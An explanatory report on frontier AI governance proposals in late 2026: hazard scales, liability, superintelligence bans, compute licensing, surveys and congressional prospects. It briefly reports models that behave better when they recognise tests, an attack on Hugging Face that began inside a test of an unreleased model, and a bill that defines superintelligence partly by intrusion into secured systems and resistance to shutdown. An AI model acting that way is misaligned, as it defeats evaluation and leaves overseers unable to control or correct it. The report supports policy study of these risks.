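A common scale of hazard levels would solve a problem with today's safety frameworks, in which each company defines its own danger levels and can redefine them. But while nuclear regulators can weigh uranium, an AI model's hazard level has to be judged from tests, and some models recognise tests and behave better during them. A scale could be published within six months, but finding out whether it works would probably take longer. The first version could use what is easy to observe, such as whether a model can act on the internet without supervision, and be refined later.

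The document's liability rules apply only to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Under them, companies that knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings could have to pay for the resulting harm. The rules would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with defence. The strict liability Porcaro wants would cover such an attack, and two bills listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Lorica thinks insurers would have difficulty pricing the risks because there is almost no history of claims.

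Others want much the same structure. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 combines federal standards with continuous testing and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the law, including access to models, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop dangerous work.

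### A slowdown or a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think these measures fall far short. Podcasts Distilled's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a summary of an interview with Soares, reports that he considers building superhuman AI with current methods a "death sentence". He argues that developers grow these systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with alien drives that nobody can control. He wants a worldwide ban on research towards superintelligence. If he is right, even a perfect model card and perfect security wouldn't make such a system safe, because the company that built it still couldn't control it.

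Wiblin is less certain of disaster, but he thinks it more likely than not that companies will build misaligned superintelligence unless they get more time. At a minimum, he wants to slow the race while models are around human level, so that companies can test the models and check their work. He expects only another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, to create enough support. He wants some people to draft good laws now, because legislators will be angry and in a hurry when they need them. He expects the better-informed groups to rally around "ban superintelligence" after a severe shock, since they can easily explain that message to the public.

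Advocates of a ban disagree about whether it should ever end. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute would lift it once there is consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it, according to Shapira, who hosted Tegmark's debate with Ball. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make the ban permanent, and would also suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements. Companies that violated the law could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

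Crowell & Moring reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. The bill might already ban models that companies are selling if any one of these abilities were enough, but if a system had to have them all, a developer could stay within the law by removing one.

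People also mean different things by a slowdown. The ten-year delay that the AI Futures Project recommends would hardly feel slow to most people, because only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

| Programme | Disclosure | Security | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Reports on the gravest risks, which private bodies verify | Private bodies check it | No proposal | Federal testing |
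| IFP | Compulsory for risk management and incidents | Agreed guidelines, tried out in a government facility | Whistleblower protection | CAISI and research on verification |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Known risks of defence AI, reported to the government | Set by hazard level; federal examiners check it | No proposal | Agencies contribute their own resources |
| Wiblin | Incident reports and testimony to Congress | A condition for training stronger models | Whistleblower protection | CAISI |

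The plan includes almost no personnel vetting. This is a serious omission because federal examiners would have full access to every leading company, which would make their job one of the most useful a foreign spy could get.

### Whether a pause needs the measures

Supporters of the measures can argue that even a ban depends on them. A government that orders a halt has to know who is training which models. It also has to keep the existing weights secure, since a thief could continue the work after the owner has stopped. And it needs inspectors it can trust, because a bribed one could report that a busy data centre is idle.

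A short halt in one country requires little from these measures. The leading American developers are few and well known. In June, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter, and OpenAI has twice chosen to pause training. The argument for the measures is much stronger if a halt has to last for years and include China.

One reply is that an international halt could be enforced by controlling chips. Training a frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or files. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes requiring a licence for any training run above 10^25 computing operations and another for any data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre just below the second limit would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the first. So a single unlicensed site could not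 train such a model quickly, though forty working together could in theory do it in a month.

Chip control would make some of the measures less important. Inspectors who count chips don't need a model card, and a stolen model is less useful to a thief who can't get the hardware to run many copies. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so theft would still matter. The limits on computing power for training would have to fall over time. If better algorithms keep making computing power three times as effective each year, then after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took nine times as much computing power.

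Countries that distrust each other also need a way to check compliance. IFP recommends developing the technology for this, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and having intelligence agencies monitor foreign computing in the meantime. A treaty that relied on such technology would also take a long time to prepare. So a long halt needs trustworthy inspectors and some protection for weights, both of which take time to prepare, but it doesn't need all four measures. Model cards and safety research matter more for deciding when to end the halt.

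### What experts and the public support

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies should do, and 51 replied. For several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits of models, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed. On average, 85% supported each practice and fewer than 5% opposed it.

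Company staff supported the practices more than academics did. Avoiding sudden jumps in ability drew the most opposition, at 16%. This is the closest to slowing down of the practices the survey singles out. Telling other laboratories about one's plans was the only practice that fewer than half of respondents supported, though companies would have to do something like it to coordinate their pace.

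Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so the results don't represent AI researchers in general. They asked about each practice separately, so someone could strongly agree with 40 statements without saying which five a company should carry out first, or which would still help if human-level AI were two years away. The survey shows that these experts considered the measures worthwhile in 2023, but not that they considered them sufficient.

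Public polls leave similar gaps. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. As he reports it, the question was about keeping rules and mentioned no downside except slower development, so we can't infer how many people would accept a ban or a Chinese lead. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but this doesn't show what people want done.

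In a November exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The wording combines AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills. Pollsters would learn more about support for safety measures by asking whether companies should have to secure their models against theft before training stronger ones, even if this delayed new products by a year.

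### The new Congress

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An AI bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican members of the House. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Sanders said the president might still be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day".

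The measures have better prospects than a ban. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Congress can also hold hearings without the president's consent or a new law. Wiblin suggests asking company staff under oath which models they are training and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. That could produce information within weeks.

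A popular bill can still leave out the kind of incident it should cover. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order the most powerful systems to slow down or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

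A federal law could also weaken the protections that already exist. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft on which the act is based was the best federal framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The proposal that Trahan summarised on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. If the final version instead suspended state laws at once while federal officials took a year to write their own rules, companies could have fewer duties in 2027 than they have now.
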